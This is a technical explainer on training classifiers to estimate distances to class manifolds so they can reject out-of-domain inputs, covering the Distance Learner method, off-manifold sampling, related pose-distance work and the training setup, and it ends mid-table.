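# Learned distance to class manifolds as a way to reject out-of-domain inputs

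## What distance to a class manifold is, and why it allows rejection

A classifier assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. Neural networks usually do this with a softmax. The network computes one score per class, $z_1,\dots,z_C$, and the softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, $e^{z_c}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The class with the largest number is the prediction, and that number is the network's confidence. A network can instead output estimates of how far the input lies from the region of input space that each class occupies. It then picks the nearest class, or rejects the input (answers "none of these") if even that class is too far away.

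Chetan and Kwatra proposed training a classifier this way in *Distance Learner* (2022), while at Microsoft Research India. The paper also appears in the proceedings of a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (Chetan and Kwatra, 2024).

### Why a softmax cannot reject

Ordinary training assumes that no classes exist beyond those in the data, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the closed set assumption. A network with the classes cat and dog has only two possible answers for a photograph of a car, both wrong. Inputs like the car, which belong to none of the training classes, are *out-of-domain*. The softmax builds in the closed set assumption because its outputs add up to one whatever the input, so there is no "none of the above", as *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) notes.

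The softmax outputs also depend only on the differences between scores, so they lose the absolute distances needed to decide whether to reject an input. If the scores were the negated distances to two classes, an input at distances 0.02 and 0.32 would get a confidence of 57%, and so would an input at distances 50.02 and 50.32.

In practice the confidence often stays high on inputs that have nothing to do with the classes. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured it for an ordinary network that classifies images into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its confidence averaged 97.98% on test images from those classes, 84.22% on photographs of house numbers and 87.45% on uniform random noise. With ten classes, the confidence cannot fall below 10%. The effect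 varies widely with the data. Their network for handwritten digits averaged only 27.20% on uniform noise, but 82.18% on handwritten letters.

Confidence still helps somewhat to detect out-of-domain inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used it to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers and got an AUROC of 85%. AUROC is the probability that a random out-of-domain input gets a more abnormal score than a random in-domain one, so chance is 50%. But they also proved that for ReLU networks, a common type, confidence approaches 100% far from the data in almost every direction, under a mild condition.

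In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) note that the regions a classifier assigns to its classes typically extend without limit past the data. As a remedy, they add a "reject" class and train it on artificial points just outside the data. This closed the regions in two-dimensional tests, but they could not guarantee that it always would.

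Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace classifiers that may abstain back to 1970. They write such a model as a function that returns either a class or the symbol ∅, and they separate two reasons for returning ∅. In *ambiguity rejection*, the input falls in a region where the model cannot recover the right answer, for instance because the classes overlap there. In *novelty rejection*, which some authors call distance rejection, the input is too unlike anything in the training data. Learned distance is a tool for novelty rejection.

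### Class manifolds

An image with $n$ pixel values is a point in $\mathbb{R}^n$, so a class of images is a set of points, and the distance to the class depends on the shape of that set. An $m$-dimensional manifold is a set that looks like flat $m$-dimensional space near each of its points. It is a curve if $m=1$ and a surface if $m=2$. The *manifold hypothesis* is that many high-dimensional datasets, including image datasets, lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension.

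*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) includes a standard illustration, a set of 698 pictures of one sculpted face. Each picture has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, but only three parameters vary, two for the camera's position and one for the lighting. The pictures should therefore lie on a three-dimensional manifold inside a 4,096-dimensional space.

The *class manifold* $M_c$ is a low-dimensional surface in the $n$-dimensional input space. The inputs of class $c$ are assumed to lie on or near it. At any point on the manifold, $m$ independent directions, called *tangent directions*, run along it. The remaining $n-m$ independent directions, called *normal directions*, are perpendicular to it, and their number is the *codimension*. Roughly speaking, a short step in a tangent direction turns a handwritten 1 into a slightly more slanted 1, and a step in a normal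 direction turns it into something that is no longer quite a handwritten digit.

For images the codimension is large. The same survey puts the dimension of the handwritten 1s in the MNIST dataset at between 8 and 11, and each image has 784 pixels, which leaves at least 773 normal directions. A step in a random direction has, on average, a share $(n-m)/n$ of its squared length in the normal directions, here about 99%. Random noise therefore moves an image almost perpendicular to its manifold, which makes distance from the manifold a sensitive way to detect the noise.

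Schulte and Rügamer (2026) write in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the validity of the hypothesis "remains debated". They also show that the usual estimators underestimate dimension by more as the true dimension grows, so codimensions like the one above may be too high. Even for the handwritten 1s, the estimates in the survey range from 7.92 to 84.66.

The distance method also needs each class to have its own manifold, reasonably well separated from the others. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) tested this indirectly. A generator that maps noise to images continuously cannot produce a set of images made up of separate pieces. So if the classes are separate pieces, one generator per class should outperform a single generator that uses the same amount of computation.

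On MNIST, dividing the images by class lowered the FID, a measure of the gap between generated and real images, from 19.1 to 13.5, while dividing them at random raised it to 23.7. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, dividing by class raised the FID from 145.0 to 209.9, and Brown and colleagues suspect this is because each class has too few images. They also found that the estimated dimension differs from class to class in most of their datasets. Chetan and Kwatra use a single $m$ for all classes, but the definition of distance does not require this.

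### The distance field and the rejection rule

The distance from a point $x$ to a manifold $M$ is the length of the shortest straight line from $x$ to any point of $M$:

$$d(x,M)=\min_{p\in M}\|x-p\|.$$

The function that gives this number for every $x$ in the input space is the *distance field* of $M$. It completely determines the manifold's shape, since $M$ is the set of points where the field is zero. Distance fields also appear outside classification. In *A Non-Adversarial Approach to Idempotent Generative Modelling*, Al-Jaff, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) trained a network to move arbitrary points onto the data manifold. They found that the length of the move resembled the distance field near the manifold, although their training objective contained no distances to the manifold.

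A Distance Learner has one output per class, and each output approximates $d(x,M_c)$ for its class. With exact distances the decision rule would be:

- find the class $c$ with the smallest $d(x,M_c)$;
- if that distance is at most the *tolerance* $tol$, answer $c$;
- otherwise reject $x$ as out-of-domain.

The tolerance is the largest distance at which an input still counts as belonging to a class, and one can set it from domain knowledge or validation data. The accepted inputs form a sleeve of thickness $tol$ around each class manifold. If the manifolds are bounded, so are the sleeves, unlike the open regions of a softmax classifier. The rule then rejects everything outside the sleeves, including kinds of input that nobody thought of when collecting the data.

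However, the rule measures Euclidean distance between lists of pixel values. By that measure, a picture of an unrelated object may be close to a picture of a cat, and a picture of a cat in unusual light may be far from other cat pictures. Even with an exact distance field, the rule would still wrongly accept some unrelated objects and reject some cats.

### Two concentric spheres

A network's distances are easiest to check on data where a formula gives the true distances. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) introduced a dataset of two concentric spheres, one for each class, with radii 1.0 and 1.3 (they call the choice of 1.3 arbitrary). Each sphere was a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, so its codimension was 1. Chetan and Kwatra kept the radii but mostly used spheres of much higher codimension,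 such as 50-dimensional spheres in $\mathbb{R}^{500}$, because real images seem to have high codimension. When the sphere's dimension $m$ is 1, the spheres are circles and can be drawn.

An $m$-sphere, meaning a sphere whose surface has $m$ dimensions, fits into a flat subspace of $m+1$ dimensions. A circle fits into a plane. Let the sphere have radius $r$ and its centre at the origin, and let $P$ be the perpendicular projection onto that subspace, so that $Px$ is the shadow of $x$ on it. For any point $p$ of the sphere,

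$$x-p=(Px-p)+(x-Px).$$

The part $Px-p$ lies in the subspace and $x-Px$ is perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras $\|x-p\|^2=\|Px-p\|^2+\|x-Px\|^2$. Only $\|Px-p\|$ depends on $p$. It is smallest when $p$ lies on the same ray from the centre as $Px$, where it equals the difference between $\|Px\|$ and $r$. Hence

$$d(x,M)=\sqrt{(\|Px\|-r)^2+\|x-Px\|^2}.$$

Chetan and Kwatra also shift and rotate their spheres at random, which changes the centre and the subspace but not the distances. Gilmer and colleagues use the codimension-1 case, where $Px=x$ and the formula reduces to the difference between $\|x\|$ and $r$.

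As an example, the inner and outer classes are circles of radius 1 and 1.3, centred at the origin in the horizontal plane of three-dimensional space. The point $x=(0.9,\,1.2,\,0.2)$ is 0.2 above the plane, and its projection onto the plane is $\sqrt{0.81+1.44}=1.5$ from the origin. Its distance is therefore $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.2^2}\approx 0.539$ to the inner circle and $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2}\approx 0.283$ to the outer circle. With a tolerance of 0.14, a value that Chetan and Kwatra used for concentric spheres, the rule rejects $x$ because both distances exceed the tolerance. It accepts $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0.1)$, which is 0.1 from the inner circle and about 0.316 from the outer one, as a member of the inner class.

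A point in the plane at radius 1.15 lies 0.15 from both circles, so the two classes tie. A tolerance of 0.14 rejects the point, but a tolerance of 0.16 accepts it. The rule therefore rejects ambiguous inputs only when the tolerance is small compared with the gap between the classes.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a softmax-style classifier on the same data, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet it confidently placed some points of length greater than 2 on the inner sphere. These points are more than 1.0 from the inner sphere and more than 0.7 from the outer one, so a classifier using exact distances would have rejected them at any tolerance up to 0.7.

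### Properties of an exact distance

Moving an input by some length never changes its distance to a manifold by more than that length. If $q$ is the point of $M$ nearest to $x$, then for any other input $y$

$$d(y,M)\le\|y-q\|\le\|y-x\|+d(x,M),$$

and the same holds with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. A function with this property is *1-Lipschitz*. For rejection it means a safety margin: the point above, at distance 0.283 with a tolerance of 0.14, stays rejected under every change to it shorter than 0.143. A network's approximation of the distance need not have this property.

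Away from the manifold, the gradient of the distance has length exactly 1 wherever it exists, which is called the *eikonal condition*. The length is at most 1 because the distance is 1-Lipschitz. Moving from $x$ straight towards its nearest point on $M$ reduces the distance by the length moved, so the slope in that direction is −1 and the gradient's length must also be at least 1. *The Geometry of Efficient Nonconvex Sampling* (2026) gives this proof for sets with an interior, which a thin manifold lacks, but the argument uses only that the set is closed (contains its limit points).

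The gradient of the distance points directly away from the nearest point. *Submanifolds of class $C^{1,\alpha}$ and sets with positive $\mu$-reach* (Borrelli, Follet and Thibert, 2026) also shows that the line from $x$ to its nearest point meets a smooth manifold at a right angle, unless that point is on an edge of the manifold. The gradient is therefore normal to the manifold there. At $(0.9,\,1.2,\,0.2)$, the gradient of the distance to the outer circle has outward and upward components of about 0.707 each, and its length is 1.

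Off the manifold, the distance function has no gradient at exactly those points $x$ that have more than one nearest point on the manifold. These points form the *medial axis*, and the distance from the manifold to its medial axis is the *reach*. For a circle in three-dimensional space, the medial axis is the line through the centre perpendicular to the circle's plane, because each point on that line is equally far from every point of the circle. The reach is the circle's radius. The gradient also does not exist on the manifold itself, because the distance is zero there and rises along every normal direction, forming a crease like that of $|t|$ at $t=0$.

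The smallest of the class distances is the distance to the union of the class manifolds, so the same facts hold for it. Its medial axis also includes the points where two classes tie for nearest. For the two spheres, these are the points with $\|Px\|=1.15$, whatever their height off the subspace, because the height adds the same amount to both squared distances. This surface is the boundary between the two classes under the nearest-class rule. It comes within 0.15 of each sphere, so the reach drops from 1.0 for the inner sphere alone to 0.15 for the pair.

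If a step off a manifold along a normal direction is shorter than the reach, it ends at a distance from the manifold equal to the step's length. If the step is longer than the reach, the distance can be less than its length. For example, a step of 1.2 from the inner circle towards its centre passes the centre and ends 0.8 from the far side.

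## Making training points whose distance is known

By assumption, every point in a labelled dataset lies on its class manifold, so its distance to its own class is zero. Training on these points alone would teach a network where the distance is zero but not how it grows away from the manifold. The network also needs off-manifold points, which are synthetic points at a known positive distance.

Chetan and Kwatra start from a training example and step off the manifold by a chosen length, which then serves as the new point's label. An alternative is to scatter random points over the input space and measure how far each is from the nearest training example. They object that this needs a search through the whole dataset for every new point, and that few random points land near a manifold, where the distances have to be precise.

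### From a training point to an off-manifold point

The step has to run in a normal direction, because a short step in a tangent direction leaves the distance at almost zero. The method therefore estimates the tangent and normal directions at each training point $x$ from the points around it, and then takes the step:

1. Find the $k$ nearest neighbours $x_1,\dots,x_k$ of $x$ within its class and form the differences $x_j-x$. If the neighbours are close, the manifold is nearly flat between them and the differences run almost along it.
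2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. PCA finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. The first $m$ directions, each of length 1, form the tangent basis. The rest mostly reflect curvature.
3. Compute a basis of the $n-m$ directions perpendicular to the whole tangent basis. This is the null space of the matrix whose rows are the tangent vectors, and a standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, gives it.
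4. Draw a random unit vector $u$ from the tangent directions and a random unit vector $\nu$ from the normal directions.
5. Draw a tangent step $\delta_T$ uniformly between 0 and a small maximum, and a normal step $\delta_N$ uniformly between 0 and the band width. The new point is

$$x'=x+\delta_T\,u+\delta_N\,\nu,$$

and its label is $\delta_N$.

Repeating steps 4 and 5 produces any number of off-manifold points per training point. The known distance is the target only for the point's own class. For every other class, the target is the far label, a fixed large value.

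For two concentric 50-dimensional spheres in $\mathbb{R}^{500}$, Chetan and Kwatra's released code uses 51 neighbours, a maximum tangent step of 0.001 and a band width of 0.14. It makes six million off-manifold points from half a million points on the spheres.

On these spheres, step 1 has to search for neighbours within each class. The paper's version searches the whole dataset, assuming that close neighbours belong to the same manifold, which fails here. If each sphere has 250,000 evenly spread points, a point on the outer sphere is typically about 1.2 from its nearest neighbour on the same sphere, but only about 1.1 from the nearest point on the inner one.

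Step 3 takes a lot of computation and memory for large inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a full normal basis at a single image would contain more than 22 billion numbers. We can get a random normal direction without the full basis by drawing a vector with independent standard normal coordinates in $\mathbb{R}^n$, subtracting its components along the $m$ tangent vectors, and scaling the remainder to length 1.

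### How far the label is from the true distance

The label would be exact on a flat manifold, but on a curved one the tangent step leaves the manifold slightly. On the unit circle, for example, a tangent step and an outward normal step of 0.1 each move the training point $(1,0)$ to $(1.1,\,0.1)$. This point is $\sqrt{1.22}\approx1.1045$ from the centre, so its true distance to the circle is about 0.1045 rather than the labelled 0.1. An inward normal step gives $(0.9,\,0.1)$ instead, whose true distance is about 0.0945.

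| Tangent step | Normal step (the label) | Direction of the normal step | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | outward | 0.1045 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | inward | 0.0945 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | perpendicular to the circle's plane | 0.1001 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | outward | 0.2083 |
| 0.001 | 0.14 | outward | 0.1400 |

For a circle of radius $r$, the error is roughly $\delta_T^2/\bigl(2(r\pm\delta_N)\bigr)$, with plus for outward steps and minus for inward ones. At the released setting of $\delta_T = 0.001$, the error on the unit circle is below one millionth. But such a short tangent step leaves the new points very close to the training points they came from, so they do not fill the gaps between training points.

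The third row of the table shows why high codimension helps. When the normal step leaves the circle's plane, it is perpendicular to the small offset within the plane, so by Pythagoras the offset hardly changes the total distance. With 450 normal directions, most of every random step is perpendicular to the offset.

Since $x$ lies on the manifold, the true distance of $x'$ cannot exceed the straight-line distance from $x$ to $x'$, which is $\sqrt{\delta_T^2+\delta_N^2}$. The label can therefore understate the true distance by at most the length of the tangent step. No comparable bound limits how far the label can overstate it, and a network that learns overstated distances will reject inputs it should accept.

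A step along the normal that is longer than the manifold's reach can end less than its own length from the manifold, which makes the distance label too large. The risk is greatest where the manifold bends tightly or folds back close to itself. Chetan and Kwatra show this failure and advise choosing the two maximum steps to suit the curvature, which in practice means keeping the band width below the reach. Their band width of 0.14 is far below the inner sphere's reach of 1.0 and just below the reach of 0.15 for the two spheres taken together.

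When data is sparse, distant neighbours can tilt the estimated directions. If the estimated normal is at an angle $\alpha$ to the true one and the manifold is nearly flat over the step, the true distance is $\delta_N\cos\alpha$ rather than the labelled $\delta_N$. A tilt of 10° makes the true distance 1.5% shorter than the label, 30° makes it 13% shorter, and 60° makes it 50% shorter.

This problem barely shows on the concentric spheres. With 250,000 points on a 50-dimensional unit sphere, the nearest neighbour is typically about 0.9 away, almost a full radius, so "local" PCA is not local. But the sphere lies in a flat 51-dimensional subspace, and so do the differences between neighbours and the tangent basis computed from them. The 449 directions perpendicular to that subspace are exactly normal to the sphere, however far apart the neighbours are. PCA can get only one of the 450 normal directions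 wrong, and even a complete error there shortens the average distance by only about 0.1%. Success on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that local PCA would work for images, whose manifolds need not fit into a flat subspace with one extra dimension.

The estimate failed on Chetan and Kwatra's other high-dimensional dataset, two intertwined 50-dimensional Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into spirals) in $\mathbb{R}^{500}$, which they used to test robustness to adversarial inputs. They report that the inferred manifold approximated the real one poorly, so they computed the normals from the roll's formula instead.

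The spacing of the data is a likely reason. Of the roll's 50 coordinates, 49 run from 0 to 21, while the spiral is only about 6 across. Even with six million points, a typical point would have no neighbour within a distance of 25. Its nearest neighbours therefore come from all round the spiral and are a poor guide to its direction at that point. Again only one normal direction is affected, but it leads to the other roll, so an error in it may matter much more for an attack than for the average label. Real datasets have no formula for the normals, and Chetan and Kwatra acknowledge that such datasets may need a better estimate of the local manifold.

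**A wrong guess of $m$.** The method needs the manifold's dimension as an input. If the guess $m'$ is too low, some tangent directions end up in the normal basis, and steps along them raise the label without raising the distance. On a locally flat manifold, with evenly drawn directions, the typical true distance is

$$\delta_N\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{n-m'}}.$$

For the handwritten 1s of MNIST, whose estimated dimension ranges from about 8 to 85, guessing 8 when the true dimension is 85 would make the distance labels only about 5% too large. In low dimensions, the entire labeled distance can be error. If the method mistakes a surface in three-dimensional space for a curve, a "normal" step may run entirely along the surface, so a point at distance zero gets a label of 0.14.

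If the guessed dimension is too high, the labels stay nearly correct, but some normal directions end up in the tangent basis, and off-manifold points move along them by at most the tiny tangent step. With a guess of 85 and a true dimension of 8, the training points would provide no information about 77 normal directions.

The method also assumes that every training point lies exactly on its manifold. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate moves a point by about 0.01 along any one normal direction, but over 450 normal directions the total displacement is about $0.01\sqrt{450}\approx0.21$, more than the band width of 0.14. A point labeled 0 would then be about 0.21 from the manifold, and a point labeled 0.14 would be about 0.25 from it.

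### Which parts of the band the points cover

Correct distance labels help only in regions that contain training points. In step 4, as the paper describes it, each coefficient of the random vector is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Because no coefficient is negative, all the normal directions generated at a given training point fall in the same orthant of the normal basis, out of $2^{450}$ orthants.

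For two such vectors with coefficients $a_i$ and $b_i$, the average of $a_ib_i$ is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$, and the average of $a_i^2$ is $\tfrac13$. In high dimension the cosine of the angle between them is therefore close to

$$\frac{1/4}{1/3}=0.75,$$

an angle of about 41°. Evenly drawn directions in 450 dimensions would be almost perpendicular, with cosines of around ±0.05. In codimension 1 the draw has only one possible outcome, so all off-manifold points made from one training point lie on the same side of the manifold.

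If the experiments followed this description, test points made in the same way would share the bias, and a low test error would be weak evidence that the model handles noise in other directions. The bias may be milder over the whole dataset, because the factorisation in step 3 can return a differently oriented basis at each training point. Drawing the coefficients from a standard normal distribution would remove the bias.

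Sampling directions uniformly still leaves most of the band empty. Among six million random directions in 450 dimensions, the closest to a new random direction is about 76° away. The network therefore cannot rely on training points in similar directions and has to learn that distance grows in the same way along every normal direction.

This matters most between the classes. For the concentric spheres, only the radial direction leads from one sphere to the other. A normal step of 0.14 in a uniformly random direction typically moves a point radially by $0.14/\sqrt{450}\approx0.007$, while the gap between the spheres is 0.3. So the training set has almost no off-manifold points across most of that gap, even though the labels are accurate.

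The step lengths also need care, because points spread evenly by volume would nearly all have a label of almost exactly 0.14. Near an $m$-dimensional manifold, the volume within distance $t$ grows like $t^{\,n-m}$. With codimension $n-m=450$, the inner 90% of the band's width contains only $0.9^{450}$ of its volume, about $3\times10^{-21}$, and half of the volume lies in the outermost 0.15% of the width. Step 5 therefore draws the length separately, which gives every distance in the band an equal share of the points.

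Chetan and Kwatra use the same volume formula to explain how many points they need. For one-dimensional Swiss rolls, they needed 50,000 off-manifold points at $n=2$ and one million at $n=500$. They attribute this modest increase to the small band width, since a small number raised to a high power is tiny. But whether the band width is a small number depends on the unit of length. With a unit one tenth as long, the band width of 0.4 becomes 4 and the volume becomes enormous, although the learning problem is the same. A more plausible explanation is that the distance function is simple, so the network can learn it without training points throughout the volume.

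### Normal steps with a check on the label

Rayas Fernández, Sutanto and colleagues had used a similar method in robotics two years earlier. In *Learning Manifolds for Sequential Motion Planning* (2020), they trained a network called ECoMaNN to learn from examples which joint positions of a robot arm satisfy a constraint, such as keeping a cup upright. These positions form a manifold in the space of all joint positions. The researchers also found the normal directions by local PCA, but stepped only along the individual vectors of the normal basis, forwards and backwards, in multiples of a small fixed length. In codimension 2 or more, this produces no points in the directions between the basis vectors.

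A fuller version by Sutanto, Rayas Fernández and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Equality Constraints for Motion Planning on Manifolds*, samples directions from the whole normal space, with coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution. It does not need the codimension as an input, because it uses PCA to find the variance of the neighbours along each direction and separates tangent from normal directions where the variance drops most. Step lengths are measured in units of the square root of the average tangent variance, so the steps are longer where the neighbours are further apart.

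It also checks each new point, and discards it if its nearest training point is not the one it started from. This removes points whose step passed the centre of a sphere. It also removes points reached by long steps along badly tilted normals, because they end up nearer to a neighbouring training point. The check requires one nearest-neighbour search per new point, the kind of search the Distance Learner was designed to avoid.

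Sutanto and colleagues measured the effect of off-manifold training points by starting from random positions and following the network's output downhill to where it equals zero. A run counted as a success if it ended within 0.1 of the true manifold. Without off-manifold points, the success rate fell from 98.67% to 9.00% for a sphere in three-dimensional space, from 100% to 16.67% for a circle, and from 92.33% to 3.67% for a robot arm whose tip must stay on a plane.

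The points do not account for all of the improvement, because training without them also removes several extra losses that compare pairs of off-manifold points. Dropping only those losses lowered the rate for the sphere to 17.33%.

Wider bands also raised the success rate on the sphere, which was 5.00%, 12.33%, 83.67% and 97.33% with steps of at most 1, 2, 3 and 7 units. The 3-unit result had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across runs. Random starting positions are often far from the sphere, where a network trained only on a thin band gives poor guidance. Widening the band takes more computation and eventually leads to the curvature problem.

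With noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to the data, the rate was still 82.00% for the sphere and 89.33% for the circle. But the sphere has only one normal direction and the circle two, so the noise moved points only about 0.01 off the manifold. None of the paper's datasets has more than six dimensions, so the results provide little evidence about codimensions in the hundreds.

### Random noise with labels from the nearest neighbour

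*Pose-NDF* (Tiwari, Antić and colleagues, 2022) makes off-manifold training points by adding random noise to recorded human body poses, without using tangent or normal directions. It describes each pose by the rotations of 21 joints, each written as four numbers, and treats the plausible poses as a manifold in this 84-dimensional space. The distance between two poses is a weighted combination of the angles between their joint rotations, so it is not Euclidean. Training begins with poses far from the manifold and gradually brings in more that are close to it.

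One test used the learned distance to repair recorded motions that had been corrupted so that points on the body's surface moved by 9.3 cm on average. The remaining error was between 7.96 and 8.46 cm, depending on the length of the motion. That was better than two earlier models, but it removed only a small part of the noise.

He, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) point out in *NRDF* that Gaussian noise produces almost no training points close to the recorded poses, where the network needs the most detail. If each of $N$ coordinates receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared length of the displacement averages $N\sigma^2$. The length is therefore close to $\sigma\sqrt N$, with a standard deviation of only about $0.7\sigma$, however large $N$ is. With 84 coordinates, about 95% of the displacements are between $7.8\sigma$ and $10.5\sigma$ long, so the points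 form a thin shell round each recorded pose. Mixing several noise levels, which staged training allows, adds more shells but controls the distances only indirectly.

He and colleagues first draw a distance, then a direction. The distance can come from any distribution. Their choices include the half-normal distribution (the absolute value of a normal random number) and the exponential distribution, both of which put most points near the manifold. They draw the direction uniformly from all directions in pose space, including those tangent to the manifold. After moving the pose, they find the nearest recorded pose and use the distance to it as the label. The labels are slightly smaller on average than the distances drawn, because the nearest pose is sometimes not the one they started from.

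Their ablation isolates the effect of the training points. Pose-NDF left an error of 25.04 cm when removing noise from poses. Changing only the training data reduced it to 15.15 cm, and the complete method, which also changes the distance measure and how poses move onto the manifold, reached 14.32 cm. The training points account for more than nine tenths of the improvement, although with the new points alone the repair needed 100 steps on average instead of 40. The test measures how well the network moves a pose back to the manifold, which depends on the gradient of its output as well as the distance, and it does not measure rejection.

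Labels from the nearest neighbour need neither $m$ nor a tangent basis, and they correct steps that overshoot. However, they measure the distance to a finite set of examples, which is never smaller than the distance to the manifold. For example, a point on a flat manifold halfway between two examples 0.2 apart gets the label 0.1, although its true distance is 0. With 250,000 examples on the 50-dimensional unit sphere, a new point on the sphere would typically get a label of about 0.9. The method suits data whose examples are close together compared with the band width, and images are too sparse for that.

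Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Pose Distance Fields for Humanoid Robots*, adapted this approach to a humanoid robot with 29 joint angles. They also reject plain Gaussian noise because its samples concentrate in a shell, and instead combine half-normal lengths with uniformly random directions. They clip new poses that exceed the robot's joint limits. Clipping changes the distance to the starting pose, so they use the distance to the nearest recorded pose as the label instead of the step length.

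They also add interpolated points by mixing two randomly chosen poses, $\alpha q_a+(1-\alpha)q_b$, with $\alpha$ uniform between 0 and 1. The label again comes from the nearest recorded pose. These points fill the regions between distant poses, where short steps from a single pose rarely reach.

The complete training set has 300 million poses with their distances, and a server with ten graphics processors produced it in about ten hours. A nearest-neighbour search for every point is therefore practical at 29 dimensions. With the learned distance as an additional reward, a simulated robot learned a backflip that the baseline method failed to learn within 800 million training samples. When Gu and colleagues used the distance to help convert human motions for the robot, nine out of ten motions worked on the real machine, compared with six without it. These gains come from the learned distance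 as a whole, so they do not show how much the half-normal lengths or the interpolated points contributed.

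## Regressing the distances: loss, network and measured accuracy

A Distance Learner is trained by regression, although it is used for classification. Each training point's target for its own class is its known distance to that class's manifold, which is either zero or the length of the point's normal step. Its target for every other class is the far label $H$, which Chetan and Kwatra set to 1.0.

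### The loss

Let $y_i$ be the class of training point $x_i$ and $\delta_i$ its distance to that class's manifold. The target for class $c$ is

$$t_{i,c}=\begin{cases}\delta_i & \text{if } c=y_i,\\ H & \text{if } c\neq y_i.\end{cases}$$

Writing $f_c(x)$ for the network's output for class $c$, training minimises the mean squared error over all $N$ points and $C$ classes:

$$L=\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\bigl(f_c(x_i)-t_{i,c}\bigr)^2.$$

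For example, an off-manifold point made by stepping 0.10 away from the inner of two circles has targets of 0.10 for the inner class and 1.0 for the outer class. If the network outputs 0.12 and 0.97, the squared errors are 0.0004 and 0.0009, and the point contributes their average, 0.00065, to the loss. The error on the far label makes up more than two thirds of this but doesn't affect the decision, because 0.97 and 1.0 both clearly place the point outside the outer class. Far labels make up half of the terms in the loss with two classes and 90% with ten.

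The far label is used for convenience, because stepping off a manifold gives only the distance to that manifold, and finding the distance to another class would require the kind of search the method avoids.

### The network

The network is a plain multilayer perceptron, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer before. Its design follows earlier networks that learn the distance to the surface of a three-dimensional object. An input passes through it as follows:

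1. Two shared layers of 512 neurons process the input. Each layer computes weighted sums, applies batch normalisation, and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Batch normalisation shifts and scales each neuron's values to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the current batch of training points, followed by a learned scale and shift.
2. The network splits into one branch per class, and each branch has two more layers of the same kind.
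3. At the end of each branch, a weighted sum gives a single number $z_c$, and a sigmoid turns it into the output $f_c=1/(1+e^{-z_c})$, which lies between 0 and 1.

With 500 inputs and two classes, the network has about 1.6 million parameters, and each further class would add about half a million. Chetan and Kwatra took the branches from multi-task learning, where one network learns several related tasks. They found that branching improved the learned distances but give no figures. Their comparison model, the Standard Classifier, has the same layers but applies a softmax across the branches and trains with the usual cross-entropy loss.

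Unlike softmax outputs, sigmoid outputs need not add up to one, so they can all be large at once, as the rejection rule requires. But a sigmoid's output is always below 1, so the network cannot represent a distance of 1 or more and can only approach a far label of 1.0.

The sigmoid is also awkward close to a manifold, where the branch must learn a steeper function from a weaker training signal. To output a distance $d$, the branch must produce $z=\ln\bigl(d/(1-d)\bigr)$, which is −2.2 for a distance of 0.1, −4.6 for 0.01 and −6.9 for 0.001. For the output to rise with slope 1, as a distance should, $z$ must rise with slope $1/\bigl(d(1-d)\bigr)$, which is about 11 at a distance of 0.1 and about 101 at 0.01. The sigmoid also multiplies the training signal by $d(1-d)$, which is only about 0.01 at a distance of 0.01.

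### Datasets and training

Chetan and Kwatra tested the method on three synthetic datasets, each with two classes:

- *Separated spheres* have radius 1 and centres 2.5 apart, which leaves a gap of 0.5 between them.
- *Concentric spheres* have radii 1.0 and 1.3.
- *Intertwined Swiss rolls* follow the spiral $(\phi\sin\phi,\ \phi\cos\phi)$ for $\phi$ from 1.5 to 4.5. The second roll has radius $\phi-1$ instead of $\phi$. (The printed formula for it also swaps sine and cosine. That would make the two rolls cross, so it is presumably a misprint.)

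Chetan and Kwatra start with each manifold in $m+1$ dimensions and pad its points with zeros to reach $n$ dimensions. After the random rotation and shift, they rescale the data to fit in a unit hypercube, which they say made training much more stable.

The abstract of the 2024 version by Chetan and Kwatra, like the 2022 abstract, mentions only synthetic datasets. The only substantive change is that it calls adversarial training, a comparison method that trains on deliberately altered inputs, a "well-accepted standard" instead of "state-of-the-art".

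All models trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set) with the Adam optimiser. The learning rate rose from zero during the first 10 epochs, stayed constant until epoch 700 and then fell back to zero. For the 50-dimensional concentric spheres, the peak rate was $1.5\times10^{-5}$ and each batch had 4,096 points. The training set had half a million points on the spheres and six million off them, so training took about 1.6 million weight updates.

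Chetan and Kwatra tuned the number of off-manifold points, the learning rate and the batch size for four of their twelve settings. They did not have the time or resources to tune the other eight, but they suggest that tuning might lower those losses too.

### Measured accuracy

The Distance Learner and the Standard Classifier both classified every test point correctly, so classification accuracy cannot show how good the distances are. The test loss is more informative. The table gives its average over three training runs and the square root of that average, which is a typical error per output.

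| Dataset | $m$ | $n$ | Band width | Off-manifold training points | Test loss | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated spheres | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 1 million | $2.7\times10^{-8}$ | 0.0002 |
| Separated spheres | 1 | 50 | 0.10 | 1 million | $3.2\times10^{-7}$ | 0.0006 |
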